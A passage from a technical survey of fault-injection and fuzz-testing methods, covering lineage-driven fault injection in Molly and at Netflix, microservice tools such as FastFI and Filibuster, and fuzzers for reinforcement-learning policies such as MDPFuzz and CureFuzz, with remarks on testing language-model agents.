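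It also keeps a table with one entry for every possible delivery, listing its sender, receiver and round. Losing a message means deleting one entry, and crashing a node means deleting all of that node's entries from some round onwards. Finding a damaging fault then becomes the database problem of finding which deletions would remove a particular result.

Molly writes the formula by working down the lineage graph. Breaking a fact requires breaking every rule application that produced it, so Molly joins those conditions with "and". Breaking a rule application requires removing only one of the facts it used, so those conditions are joined with "or". The deliveries are at the bottom of the graph, and a lost message or an earlier crash can remove each one.

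Suppose node c has a record because node a sent it in round 2 and also because node b sent it in round 1. With O(a,c,2) for the loss of a's message to c in round 2, and C(a,1) for a crash of a in round 1, the formula is

(C(a,1) ∨ C(a,2) ∨ O(a,c,2)) ∧ (C(b,1) ∨ O(b,c,1)).

Molly passes formulas like this to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values for the variables that make a Boolean formula true or proves that none exist. Modern SAT solvers are fast, so nearly all the difficulty is in getting a complete formula.

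### The failure specification

Molly's failure model limits the faults it may inject with three whole numbers, ⟨EOT, EFF, Crashes⟩. EOT, for "end of time", is the number of rounds in the simulation. EFF, for "end of finite failures", is the last round in which Molly may drop messages. Crashes is the largest number of nodes it may crash. The specification ⟨6, 4, 1⟩ allows six rounds, lost messages in rounds 1 to 4, and at most one crash. EFF must be smaller than EOT, which gives the program some rounds without message loss in which to recover. If EFF is 0, Molly drops no messages and only crashes nodes.

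These numbers become extra clauses in the formula. For node c above, the specification ⟨3, 1, 1⟩ rules out losing a's message, since a sends it in round 2. One clause therefore requires a to crash. Because only one crash is allowed, the other clause requires the loss of b's message in round 1. With ⟨3, 0, 1⟩ the formula has no solution, because one crash can't remove both supports.

Molly searches for the numbers, so a tester doesn't have to guess them. It starts with EFF at 0 and lengthens the run until the program does something useful. It then raises EFF one round at a time. When it finds a violation, it lengthens the run again to check whether the program would have recovered with more time. It stops when it has a counterexample that still holds after the extra rounds or when the time allowed runs out.

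In Molly, a run violates a correctness condition only if the condition's precondition holds and its postcondition doesn't. For storage, the precondition is that the client received an acknowledgement, and the postcondition is that a working replica holds the write. Without the precondition, crashing the client before it sent anything would count as a violation. Molly therefore skips hypotheses that would also make the precondition false.

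### A match between a programmer and an adversary

Alvaro and colleagues explain the method as a match in which a programmer submits protocols and an adversary, played by Molly, picks faults. In their example, node A has to deliver a record to nodes B and C, and if any working node has the record, all working nodes must have it. The adversary may drop messages in the first two rounds and may crash one node.

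The programmer starts with a protocol in which A sends the record once to each node. B's copy depends on a single message, so the adversary drops that message and wins.

In the next version of the protocol, A keeps resending the record. The adversary can't drop messages forever, so losses alone no longer work. Crashing A at the start doesn't work either, because then no working node has the record and the condition holds trivially. But every support for B's copy begins at A, so the adversary can drop A's first message to B, let the one to C through and then crash A, leaving C with the record and B without it. Resending gives the protocol redundancy in time, but it has no redundancy in space because only A sends the record.

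The programmer then makes every node that has the record resend it to all the others. Each copy now has supports from several nodes in several rounds, so after a single clean run the formula has no allowed solution.

Real protocols don't resend forever, so in the fourth version a node stops resending once it receives an acknowledgement. In a clean run the acknowledgements arrive promptly, so the lineage contains no retries. B's copy appears to depend on A's message in round 1, or on A's message to C in round 1 followed by C's message to B in round 2. The adversary tries to cut both routes, but this also stops some acknowledgements, which triggers new retries. Each attempt reveals more supports, until the adversary has no allowed moves left.

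The last entry is a well-known broadcast protocol in which each node passes on a message the first time it receives it. The protocol is correct if nodes can crash but messages always arrive. The adversary drops A's message to B and then the copies that C passes on, so B never receives the record. Several nodes send B the message, but none of them retries, and the programmer has used the protocol where messages can be lost, which its designers had ruled out.

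### Why the search can certify a program

Every bug that Molly reports is real for the program it tested, because Molly has run the program with the reported faults and detected the violation. The formula only supplies candidate faults to test, so including too many adds runs but can't cause a false alarm.

The more unusual guarantee is that if the search ends without a counterexample, no allowed set of faults can prevent the outcome. To see why, suppose that some allowed set D does prevent it. If D left every part of a recorded support alone, all the messages in that support would arrive, and the program would take the same steps and reach the outcome. D must therefore disable something in every support that Molly has recorded, which makes it a solution of the formula. But the search ends only when the formula has no allowed solutions left, so D can't exist. The search does end, because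 there are finitely many allowed sets and each successful run eliminates at least one.

Random testing can't give this kind of assurance without trying every fault set, and neither can FATE, which skips combinations that look similar.

The argument assumes, among other things, that the program is deterministic apart from the faults. Otherwise, there is only some probability that it would take the same steps. Alvaro and colleagues note that Molly can look for bugs in randomised protocols but can't certify the protocols. Language-model agents don't meet the assumption of determinism.

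The lineage must also be complete, which is difficult because programs react to messages that don't arrive. When a timeout expires, a node may retry or take over as leader. A fault outside every recorded support could therefore set off a timeout whose consequences undo the outcome, so the lineage has to show why certain facts were absent as well as why others were present. Molly has three settings for handling absences. The first ignores them, which is quick but may miss bugs. The second uses stand-in records for the missing facts, which the team found to work well in practice. The third treats anything that might have influenced an absence as a possible cause, which adds hypotheses to test. The proof of completeness covers the third setting.

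The certificate also holds only for the given input and number of rounds, so a protocol that survives ten rounds could still break in the eleventh. The certificate covers only crashes and lost messages, not nodes that crash and return with their memory wiped, or messages with wrong contents. Alvaro and Tymon argue that delay is the most important fault to inject, because ordinary unit tests can cover explicit errors and corrupted replies. That may be reasonable for conventional services, but stale data is among the faults that agents handle worst. The formula has no natural variable for stale data, because a stale reply still arrives.

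Finally, Molly delivers messages in a fixed order and keeps all nodes in step, which greatly reduces the number of runs but hides bugs that depend on timing. Molly can check that Paxos, a protocol by which nodes agree on a value, never produces two different decisions. It can't show that Paxos always reaches a decision, because that depends on nodes telling a slow machine from a dead one, which the simulation makes easy.

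### The Kafka replication bug

The most realistic of Molly's test cases comes from Kafka, a widely used message queue that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Clients send writes to one replica, the leader, which forwards them to the replicas on a list called the in-sync replicas. The leader acknowledges a write to the client once all the replicas on the list have confirmed it. A separate service, ZooKeeper, maintains the list and removes replicas that appear to be down. Kafka's developers claimed that a system with n replicas could survive the loss of n − 1 of them.

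Kyle Kingsbury, the creator of Jepsen, doubted this claim after reading about the design of a release still in development. *Jepsen Kafka*, which he published under the pen name aphyr, describes how he tested it. He sent 1,000 writes, cut the leader off from the other replicas partway through, and later cut it off completely. After the first cut, Kafka shortened the list to the leader alone, and the leader kept acknowledging writes that no other machine had. After the second, another replica became leader without those writes. Kafka had acknowledged 987 writes and lost 520 of them.

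Molly found the same kind of bug by working back from a write that survived. The write is safe partly because replica b holds it. Replica b holds it because the leader, a, forwarded it, and a forwarded it because b was on the list. Replica b was on the list because its messages had reached ZooKeeper in time. Those messages are the weak point, since a brief network fault can stop them. Molly's counterexample drops the messages from b and c to ZooKeeper, so both leave the list. The client then writes to a, which acknowledges the write at once because it has no other replicas to wait for, and a crashes.

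Neither fault alone loses the write, because a still has the data if only b and c drop off the list, and b and c have it if a crashes while they are on the list. Losing the write requires a to accept it after the list has shrunk and crash before the others catch up.

The Molly team already knew about the bug when they wrote the model, which helped them decide what to simplify. They suspected that the problem lay in the interaction between replication and ZooKeeper, so they wrote the replication logic in about a dozen lines and reduced the ZooKeeper cluster to one abstract node. A tester without that suspicion might have simplified the wrong part. Molly automated the choice of faults, but people still decided what to model.

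Shortened replica lists continued to cause problems in Kafka. A team found and reported to the Apache Kafka project that version 0.8.1.1 could still acknowledge messages that only one machine had stored. Vanlightly's *Kafka KIP-966* describes a later problem, which KIP-966 is meant to fix, that also arises when the leader is the only replica left on the list.

### How many runs the method saves

Alvaro and colleagues tested 14 programs. Molly found a bug in seven of them and certified the other seven within bounds. For the buggy programs, they compared Molly with an injector that chose random fault sets from the same failure specification, and averaged its results over 25 trials.

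| Program | Possible fault sets | Runs to find the bug, random | Runs to find the bug, Molly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, sent once | 4,096 | 4 | 2 |
| Broadcast, A keeps resending | 41,000 | 75 | 3 |
| Broadcast, each node passes it on once | 262,000 | 116 | 5 |
| Two-phase commit | 24 | 5 | 2 |
| Two-phase commit with termination protocol | 36 | 9 | 3 |
| Three-phase commit | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 41 | 55 |
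| Kafka replication | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1,183 | 38 |

The number of possible fault sets is a poor guide to how hard a bug is to find. Three-phase commit and Kafka both have more than 10²⁵, yet random injection needed 41 runs to find the bug in three-phase commit and 1,183 to find the one in Kafka. The number of runs a random search needs depends on the share of fault sets that break the program, here roughly one in 41 and one in 1,183. The number Molly needs depends on how many ways the program can reach its outcome. Molly therefore has a large advantage when the fault sets that break the program are rare, and little or none when they are common.

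Three-phase commit, the one program on which random injection did better, is a protocol for getting several machines to agree whether to commit or abort a transaction. In Molly's counterexample, one machine crashes and the coordinator decides to abort, but the network loses the coordinator's messages to two of the others. Those two treat the coordinator as crashed and commit. Many patterns of lost messages probably have the same effect, which would explain why random injection found one so quickly.

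All seven bugs were known problems or flaws in protocols that the team chose for illustration. The two-phase commit bug, in which a crashed coordinator leaves the other machines waiting, is a textbook example. The results show that Molly can rediscover bugs in models of 4 to 25 lines, but not how often it would find new ones in full-sized software.

Molly's advantage over random search was much greater for correct programs, because random search would have to try every fault set to rule out a bug. The team gave Molly two minutes for each program and reported the largest failure specification it finished in that time. The published figures cover five of the seven certified programs.

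| Program | Rounds (EOT) | Last round with losses (EFF) | Possible fault sets | Molly's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, every node keeps resending | 11 | 10 | 8.1 × 10¹⁸ | 11 |
| Broadcast with acknowledgements | 8 | 7 | 3.1 × 10¹³ | 673 |
| Paxos | 7 | 6 | 4.8 × 10¹¹ | 173 |
| Bully leader election | 10 | 9 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 2 |
| Flux, which keeps two copies of a data stream in step | 22 | 21 | 6.2 × 10⁷⁶ | 187 |

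The number of runs Molly needs depends on how much of a protocol's redundancy each run reveals. Of the two broadcast protocols, the one that resends constantly uses all its redundancy in every run, so each run rules out a huge number of fault sets. The one with acknowledgements retries only when something goes wrong, so Molly has to trigger each fallback path before it can add that path to the formula. Testing this second protocol took about 60 times as many runs, even though it involved fewer rounds and far fewer possible fault sets.

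A run of these models takes about a tenth of a second, so 673 runs take about a minute. At the 2.6 minutes per run that MCP-Injector's agents took, 673 runs would take 29 hours. Molly's 38 runs on Kafka would take about an hour and 40 minutes, and the random injector's 1,183 would take more than two days.

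## Lineage from call traces at Netflix

Molly needs programs written in Dedalus. Netflix's video service consists of many small services (microservices) that call one another over a network, and there were too many to rewrite in Dedalus. Netflix also runs code from partners and doesn't always have the source. Alvaro and colleagues therefore rebuilt the method on a tracing system and a fault injector that Netflix already had.

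The tracing system records which services helped answer each request and which service called which. Faults are injected by a separate system, FIT (Failure Injection Testing). When a request arrives, a proxy called Zuul can attach metadata that specifies which calls should fail. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) explains that FIT can act on this metadata because Netflix's applications share a set of Java libraries. The fault affects only the marked requests, which matters because Netflix ran these tests on live traffic.

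Netflix still had no equivalent for three parts of Molly's method. It had no single definition of a successful request and no way to replay a request, and its traces didn't show redundancy.

### Deciding whether a request succeeded

Netflix's applications used status codes inconsistently, and some returned 200, the code for success, even when the user saw an error. The team instead used the metrics that televisions, game consoles and browsers send back to Netflix, which show whether the user got an error.

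Each experiment injects one set of faults into a tiny share of requests. Netflix's *Automated Failure Testing* (2016), a blog post by Kolton Andrus and Ben Schmaus, describes experiments that last 20 to 30 seconds and aim for at least ten good requests. The service discards requests in which the intended fault never happened, and it records a bug only if more than 75% of the affected requests fail.

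Some faults broke error reporting along with the request, so the team counted missing metrics as a failure. This can cause false alarms, for example when a bad software release stops the reporting, but the team preferred to investigate those cases.

The 75% rule filters out requests that fail for unrelated reasons, but it also misses faults that do damage only some of the time. With ten requests, at least eight must fail. A fault that breaks half of all requests would meet that threshold in only about 5% of experiments, and one that breaks a fifth of them about once in 13,000. The rule therefore suits software that usually handles a given fault the same way each time, but it would be a poor rule for agents.

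### Imitating replay

Netflix couldn't rerun requests the way Molly reruns programs. It had no test environment large enough, and replaying old requests on the live system wasn't safe or accurate because the data inside the services changed constantly, engineers could release a new version of any service at any time, and repeating a request could repeat its side effects.

Alvaro and colleagues instead treated requests from different users as replays of one another if they used the same services. They wrote this as

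r ∼ r′ if and only if interaction(r) = interaction(r′),

where interaction(r) is the set of services that take part when request r runs without faults. Each group of equivalent requests is a request class. The order of the calls doesn't count, since a fault in any of the services could affect the answer either way.

Zuul has to classify a request on arrival, before any trace of it exists. The team first looked for a direct link between the services used and the request's address, parameters and device, but didn't find one. The early prototype handled only requests from Falcor, a Netflix library for fetching data. A Falcor request lists the data to fetch, such as ratings or a playlist, and these lists matched the services needed to load that data. The version in the team's conference paper trains a classifier on past traces to predict the whole set of services as a single label. The classifier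 gives no prediction when its confidence is low.

The grouping assumes that requests using the same services break under the same faults. This assumption can fail because the set of services doesn't show how the calling code handles errors, and callers can handle the same fault differently. In *FastFI*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) injected a fault into the recommendation service of Online Boutique, a demonstration shop. The product page and the cart page failed, but checkout still worked. Those pages call different sets of services, so Netflix's rule would separate them anyway.

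### Learning redundancy from fallbacks

A trace of a clean run leaves out any fallback that the request didn't need. Netflix's post gives an example with four services: the API tier A, Ratings R, Playlist P, and a fourth labelled B. At first the request appears to need all of them, so the condition for breaking it is

(A ∨ R ∨ P ∨ B).

All 15 non-empty fault sets satisfy this formula, so a single trace rules out nothing useful. In the storage example, Molly's lineage of one clean run ruled out nine of 16 sets.

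The experiments supply the missing information. In the example, the service first fails Ratings, and the request succeeds without it. The new trace adds the clause (A ∨ P ∨ B), which makes the old clause redundant, so Ratings drops out. The service then fails Playlist, and the request succeeds because a fallback, PF, takes over. This adds (A ∨ PF ∨ B), and the whole condition simplifies to

A ∨ B ∨ (P ∧ PF).

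The remaining hypotheses are {A}, {B} and {P, PF}. The post also lists {PF} alone as a solution, which is a mistake because Playlist still works in that case. If an experiment breaks the request, the service records the fault set and skips every larger set that contains it.

Over time, the service builds a model of the alternatives for each request class. But it must run an experiment to learn that a service is optional or has a backup, unless an ordinary trace shows it.

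### The App Boot request

The team mainly tested App Boot, the request that loads the data a device needs to start Netflix and show the first list of videos. It involves about 100 services. In a run without faults, most of the data comes from caches, which store ready-made results. One cache, EC_MAP_LT, holds the "list of lists of movies" that a user sees after logging in.

The service selected a fault in EC_MAP_LT as a candidate for breaking App Boot and tested it on a later request of the same class. The request succeeded, and its trace had a new group of calls in place of the cache. The API tier had called a service named MAPLOLOMO, which built the list from scratch using other services and lower-level caches.

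After that, the service tested a fault in EC_MAP_LT only together with a fault in the new group. The simplified call graphs in the paper show six new services, so six pairs of faults replaced the single cache fault as hypotheses. The second graph also lacks ABCLOUD, which appeared in the first and which nobody had disabled. If the real traces also lack it, the formula would treat ABCLOUD as optional, although other requests may need it when their cached data is missing. The team acknowledges that cache misses make traces vary, and this is one way that variation could remove a real hypothesis from the search.

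The service covered the space of App Boot faults in just under 200 experiments and found 11 critical failures that could stop users from streaming, several of which needed a combination of faults. Netflix's earlier post, from January 2016, reports only five failures, one of them a combination, and slides by Alvaro and Andrus from that spring report six. InfoQ's *Monkeys in Labs Coats* (2016), a report on the talk, says that engineers had found and fixed all six. None of these sources explains the rise to 11. The service probably kept finding bugs, but every account gives about 200 experiments, so it is unclear how many experiments it took to find the last five.

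The team compares its 200 experiments with the 2¹⁰⁰ possible fault sets, or about 10³⁰. Nobody would try them all, so the comparison overstates the method's advantage. Testing at most two faults at a time among 100 services would take 5,051 experiments, including one with no faults, and the 100 single-fault experiments alone would have found some of the bugs. The team also didn't compare its method with random search, though Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein had done so for Molly. The bugs that required a combination of faults are better evidence for the method, because engineers would have had to guess which of thousands of combinations to test.

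Engineers still had to repair each bug by hand. Lorin Hochstein, another member of the team, later wrote about Netflix's automated experiments more generally in *What I have learned doing chaos at Netflix* (2018), reporting that they found vulnerabilities but that people still had to interpret the results.

### Coarse lineage and too many hypotheses

Alvaro and colleagues call their results preliminary and name two main weaknesses. Call traces are much coarser than Molly's lineage, which follows individual pieces of data. Finer lineage would rule out more fault sets and cause fewer false alarms. Coarse lineage also leaves the formula with a very large number of solutions that all look equally promising.

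The FastFI paper shows how quickly the number of solutions grows. If a request has four alternative paths of 20 services each, with no service in common, breaking it takes one fault on each path, so there are 20⁴ = 160,000 smallest hypotheses. Z3, a general-purpose solver, took about 5,800 seconds on a formula of this size. At 25 seconds per experiment, testing all the hypotheses would take 46 days, so a faster solver alone would not be enough.

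Netflix's prototype chose at random among the smallest fault sets. Alvaro and colleagues wanted to test the most likely sets first, using records of how often hardware fails, how the system is laid out and which software versions are running. A larger set can be more likely than a smaller one. Suppose Playlist and its fallback each fail 1% of the time, independently, and the API tier fails 0.005% of the time. Playlist and its fallback then fail together 0.01% of the time, twice as often as the API tier, but the prototype would test the API tier first because it is a single fault.

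FastFI also starts with single faults, and it allows larger sets only when no untested solutions of the current size remain. On Online Boutique's cart page, a search with a fixed limit of three faults made 338 injections and found no damaging sets. With a limit of four, the search found seven damaging sets in 1,360 injections, and with a limit of six it needed 18,919 to find the same seven. FastFI found them in 46 injections, compared with 121 for the Netflix method with the same gradual limit. Across four demonstration systems, FastFI cut total testing time by an average of 76% compared with earlier lineage-driven tools.

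These systems had no fallbacks, so Tan and colleagues ran several copies of each service and retried failed calls on another copy. In the fixed-limit tests, the number of damaging sets always equalled the number of APIs the request called. Each set presumably contained all the copies of one API, so a tester who knew about the copies could have listed the sets in advance. The experiments measure how efficiently a tool confirms known redundancy, not how often it finds unexpected bugs.

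The call traces in this method also leave out timing. *Growing a protocol* (Ramasubramanian, Dahlgren and colleagues), which describes using lineage-driven fault injection on a replication protocol at the search company Elastic, notes that the technique ignores concurrency and asynchrony. *SequenceFI* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a payment service that fails before it charges a customer with one that charges the customer and then loses its reply. Both failures involve the same service, but a retry is safe only in the first case.

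SequenceFI adds a condition to each fault, such as "only after the payment service has sent its response", and derives the condition from traces. It triggered the fault at the intended moment in all 450 valid trials across nine scenarios. It needed one attempt on average to find a working configuration, and its total search time was 96% shorter than that of a randomised search that also used traces. The team chose the scenarios, so the trials are better evidence that SequenceFI can time faults precisely than that it can discover which moments matter.

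### Varying the fault and testing before release

The Netflix formula determines which services to disable but not what kind of fault to use. *Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents IntelliFT, a tool that also chooses the kind of fault. It builds several faults from delays and aborted calls. For example, a "transient crash" aborts 10% of calls with error 503 (service unavailable).

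IntelliFT scores each kind of fault by dividing the number of distinct failures it has caused by the number of times the tool has injected it. If delays have caused three failures in ten injections and aborts one in ten, delays score 0.3 and aborts 0.1, and the tool favours delays. It scores services similarly, on the theory that a team that mishandled a fault in one API probably mishandled it in others. Request classes score higher when they have more untested faults and known failures, and lower as the tool tests them more.

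IntelliFT then uses two rules to remove experiments. If Ratings returns an error and the same error passes through Review and the API tier to the user, neither of them can handle it, so IntelliFT doesn't inject that fault there. It also skips larger fault sets that contain one already known to break the request, as Netflix's service does. On the demonstration system Train Ticket, the rules cut the average number of injections from 321 to 39.

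That saving depends on how the team set up the test. Train Ticket had little fault handling, so they added recovery code to a few randomly chosen calls. Most errors still went straight to the user, the case where the first rule saves the most. The test covered the two rules but not the scores, so it's unknown whether learning which kinds of fault do damage helps the search.

Filibuster instead tries every combination of errors. It runs during development, on a functional test that a programmer has already written. The test's checks define success, and replay means running the test again. *Can My Microservice Tolerate an Unreliable Database* (2024) describes how Filibuster intercepts a call before it reaches the other service and returns an error. In its example, service A calls B, C and D, and B calls E. Filibuster first tries every predefined error on the call from B to E. It then tries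 errors on A's calls to B, C and D, alone and in every combination.

Filibuster uses the structure of the calls to run fewer tests. *Distributed Execution Indexing* (2022) explains why Filibuster doesn't need to fail D and E together. A receives only B's response to E's failure, so tests that combine B's responses with a failure of D already cover the case. This works if A reacts only to B's response, not its cause. The search also has to identify each call uniquely and consistently across runs to track which combinations it has tried and determine when it has finished.

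## Fuzzing trained reinforcement-learning policies

A policy is the part of an AI system that chooses actions based on what the system observes. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. It may then act over hundreds of steps, for example by steering a simulated car ten times a second. Such a policy resembles a language-model agent more than a server does, because it learned its behaviour instead of following rules someone wrote.

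Code coverage is of little use for testing a policy or a language model, because a neural network runs the same branches on every input. Neuron coverage is an alternative that measures how many of the network's neurons the inputs activate. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) point out in *MDPFuzz* that it requires access to the network and scores each input separately, while a policy's mistakes develop over a series of steps. Their fuzzer, MDPFuzz, tracks the states that the policy passes through and needs no access to the network.

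### Choosing starts by reward, sensitivity and rarity

MDPFuzz mutates the starting state of a task, such as the positions and angles of 100 vehicles in a driving scene, and then runs the policy to the end. The oracle checks for a collision or a fall, which researchers in this field call a crash even though no program has crashed.

The team didn't count odd actions as failures on their own, because policies recover from most of them. In 1,000 simulated drives, they forced the steering hard left or right in some of the 100 frames. Doing this in one frame never caused a collision, and doing it in half of the frames caused one in only 11.5% of drives.

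MDPFuzz first fills its corpus by sampling starting states for two hours. It then repeats these steps for 12 hours:

1. Pick a saved start, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
2. Change it slightly, keeping it within limits from which a perfect policy could still succeed.
3. Run the policy and record the states and the total reward.
4. If the run crashes, report the start as a failure. Otherwise, add it to the corpus if its reward is lower than that of the start it came from, or if its sequence of states is rare.

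Sensitivity measures how much a small change to the start affects the result:

sensitivity = |r − r′| / ‖Δ‖.

Here r is the reward from the original starting state, r′ is the reward after a small random change to that state, and ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change. If moving a car by half a metre lowers the reward from 80 to 60, the sensitivity is 40. Reward plays a role similar to that of distance in directed fuzzing, since a low reward suggests that a run came close to a crash.

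To judge rarity, MDPFuzz could compare each new sequence with every saved one, but this took 54 seconds with 1,000 saved sequences and 157 seconds with 3,000. It instead estimates a probability density, which takes 0.25 seconds however many sequences it has seen. These tasks are Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The density of a whole sequence therefore breaks down into single steps:

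p = p(s₀) × ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ).

Each ratio estimates how likely the next state is, given the current one. To compute the ratios, MDPFuzz needs only two models, one for single states and one for pairs of successive states. Both are Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted sums of bell-shaped curves, fitted to the states seen so far.

Suppose a run passes through states A, B and C, and the models give p(A) = 0.5, p(A,B) = 0.1, p(B) = 0.2 and p(B,C) = 0.01. Then p for the whole sequence is 0.5 × (0.1/0.5) × (0.01/0.2) = 0.005. This is below the threshold of 0.01, so MDPFuzz saves the starting state. It also updates the models, so similar sequences look less rare.

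### Whether rarity helped

Pang and colleagues tested five policies: two that drive cars in the simulator CARLA, one for aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), one for a cooperative game (Coop Navi) and one that controls a two-legged robot (BipedalWalker). MDPFuzz found between 81 and 162 crashes per policy in 12 hours, averaged over three runs. The team reports that MDPFuzz found far fewer without its density model. On ACAS Xu, the version without the density model ran out of useful starts after about four hours, while the full version found 37 more crashes in the remaining eight. The team didn't compare either version with random testing.

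Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, reached the opposite conclusion. They first examined the published code and found several bugs. In Coop Navi, the simulator overwrote the saved initial states as it ran, so the fuzzer was mutating final states instead. In BipedalWalker, about 20% of mutations changed nothing. The density-free version existed only for BipedalWalker, and it still calculated the density without using it. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that it also did so in the original comparison, which would have slowed it down.

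They fixed the bugs and ran both versions again. The density-free fuzzer found more failures than MDPFuzz in three of the four environments, and in those three it ran the same number of tests in less than half the time. MDPFuzz found more failures in the fourth environment, CARLA.

Speed only partly explains why the density-free version found more failures. In a second experiment, Mazouni and Gotlieb rewrote both fuzzers from the paper's pseudocode, added three environments and gave each method 5,000 tests instead of a time limit. The density-free version still found 175% more failures on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA, and it did at least as well in the other five environments. The density model more than doubled the total running time everywhere except CARLA.

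Both fuzzers beat random testing in six of the seven environments and tied with it in the other, Lunar Lander, where the policy lands a spacecraft. About 0.5% of Lunar Lander starts lead to failure, and a scan of four million starts showed that the failing ones lie close together, which should have suited a fuzzer that makes small changes to promising starts. Overall, reward and sensitivity together seem to help, though the study didn't test them separately.

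Mazouni and Gotlieb tried three thresholds and 20 combinations of the density model's other two settings, but the changes made little difference and no combination was clearly best. They noticed that most density values were close to either zero or infinity. This happens because the formula multiplies 99 ratios for a run of 100 states. If each ratio is 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and if each is 1.1, it is about 12,500. Small errors in the model can therefore make a run look extremely rare or extremely common.

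The study used only three to five runs per setting. It also tested only one measure of novelty, so a better one might still help.

### Novelty as prediction error

CureFuzz, which He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, present, replaces the density model with two small neural networks. The first has random weights that never change. The second learns to copy the first one's output on the states that the fuzzer has seen. Its error is small for familiar kinds of state and large for unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as a novelty score:

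E(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²,

where T is the fixed network and P is the one that learns. A run's novelty i is the average error over its states.

CureFuzz combines this with the run's reward r and a sensitivity measure d, the distance between the final states of two runs whose starts differ slightly. The chance of picking a saved start is proportional to

e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd,

where α, β and γ are scaling constants. CureFuzz saves a new start if its novelty passes a threshold or its reward is lower than its parent's.

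He, Yang and colleagues compared CureFuzz with MDPFuzz and with G-Model, which uses a generative model to produce starting states. The table gives the average number of crashes each method found in 12 hours, over five runs.

| Policy | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
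| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

CureFuzz found 44% to 84% fewer crashes without its novelty score, which is the best evidence here that novelty can help. This is hard to reconcile with the replicability study, in which a fuzzer guided only by reward and sensitivity did better than one that also used density. Part of the explanation may be speed, since CureFuzz's analysis takes about a hundredth of a second per test and MDPFuzz's takes up to a second. But the comparison also has weaknesses. The team took both its MDPFuzz baseline and its code for mutating starts from the original, buggy package, and it didn't include random testing.

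### A comparison with random testing

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran five fuzzers and random testing five times each for 12 hours. They counted a crash only if a separately trained policy succeeded from the same start. Because of the replicability study, they used an updated version of MDPFuzz and credited its results mainly to speed, so its lead isn't evidence that density guidance helps.

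The fuzzer SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if its states resemble those of earlier runs. QDFuzz uses an evolutionary search to look for failures that differ from one another. QDFuzz is based on work by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues in *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*. MountainCar is a simple task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill.

| Method | Crashes, MountainCar | Crashes, BipedalWalker | Crashes, CARLA | Share of CARLA tests that crashed | Kinds of crash behaviour, CARLA |
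|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 6.6% | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz (updated) | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 15.2% | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 6.3% | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 7.9% | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 3.8% | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 9.0% | 4.2 |

Random testing came second on both simpler tasks, largely because it was fast. On MountainCar it ran about 627,000 tests, while CureFuzz ran about 86,000. SeqDivFuzz's early stopping seems to have used more time than it saved, since SeqDivFuzz ran about 7,400 tests on BipedalWalker while random testing ran 445,000.

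In CARLA, simulating the drive takes most of the time, and every method ran between 1,900 and 2,400 tests, so the share of tests that crashed matters more than speed. MDPFuzz's share was more than twice that of random testing, but the standard deviation of its crash count between runs was 55% of the mean. Its crashes also fell into only two kinds of behaviour, the fewest of any method.

The crash counts have the same problem as AFLFast's "unique crashes". Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as different if their starts or trajectories differ, so a fuzzer can raise its count by slightly varying a single failure. CureFuzz's result on BipedalWalker also looks odd. It found 1,000 crashes with almost no variation between runs, and the experiment supplied exactly 1,000 starting seeds. The setup may have limited it to one crash per seed.

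### Retraining on the failures found

Pang and colleagues retrained the ACAS Xu policy on the crashes MDPFuzz had found. They hand-labelled the frames of those runs with the actions that would have avoided a collision, and added an equal number of frames from random runs. A new 12-hour campaign then found 29 crashes, down from 139. The average reward on 3,000 ordinary starts barely changed, from 30.73 to 30.74, so the policy hadn't become worse at normal flying.

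He, Yang and colleagues did the same with CureFuzz's crashes and found 55 in the next campaign, which they report as a 73% reduction.

In both cases, the fuzzer that supplied the training examples also tested the retrained policy. The policy may have learned to handle the kinds of crash this fuzzer tends to find while keeping weaknesses that another would expose. Both teams also chose the easiest policy to repair. ACAS Xu chooses among five actions, so a person can label the right one, and its networks are small. By contrast, training the CARLA reinforcement-learning policy took 57 days.

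Kang and colleagues tested repair more broadly, checking the retrained policies on 1,000 held-out random starts. They report that retraining on most of the fuzzers' crashes made policies more robust, and that crashes from fuzzers designed for diversity helped most. A small set of varied failures may therefore be more useful for retraining than thousands of similar ones.

### What changes with language-model agents

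A search for faults in an AI agent has far fewer runs to learn from. At the 2.6 minutes per run that Iannillo and colleagues needed, the replicability study's 5,000 tests would take nine days, and the first 1,000, which only fill the corpus, would take 43 hours. Measuring sensitivity also takes an extra run for every schedule the search saves. The replicability study fixed the simulators' random seeds where it could, so a difference in reward came from the changed start. An agent's runs vary even from the same start, so comparing a single pair would partly measure chance.

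Agent runs are slow enough that calculating a signal adds little to their time, so the most relevant results for agents compare methods at equal numbers of tests. Density guidance gave no advantage in those comparisons. The evidence from CARLA, the slowest environment, is mixed, because density helped with the repaired original code but not with the rewritten version. A tester who adds a novelty signal to an agent search should compare it, over the same number of runs, with the same search without the signal and with random choice.

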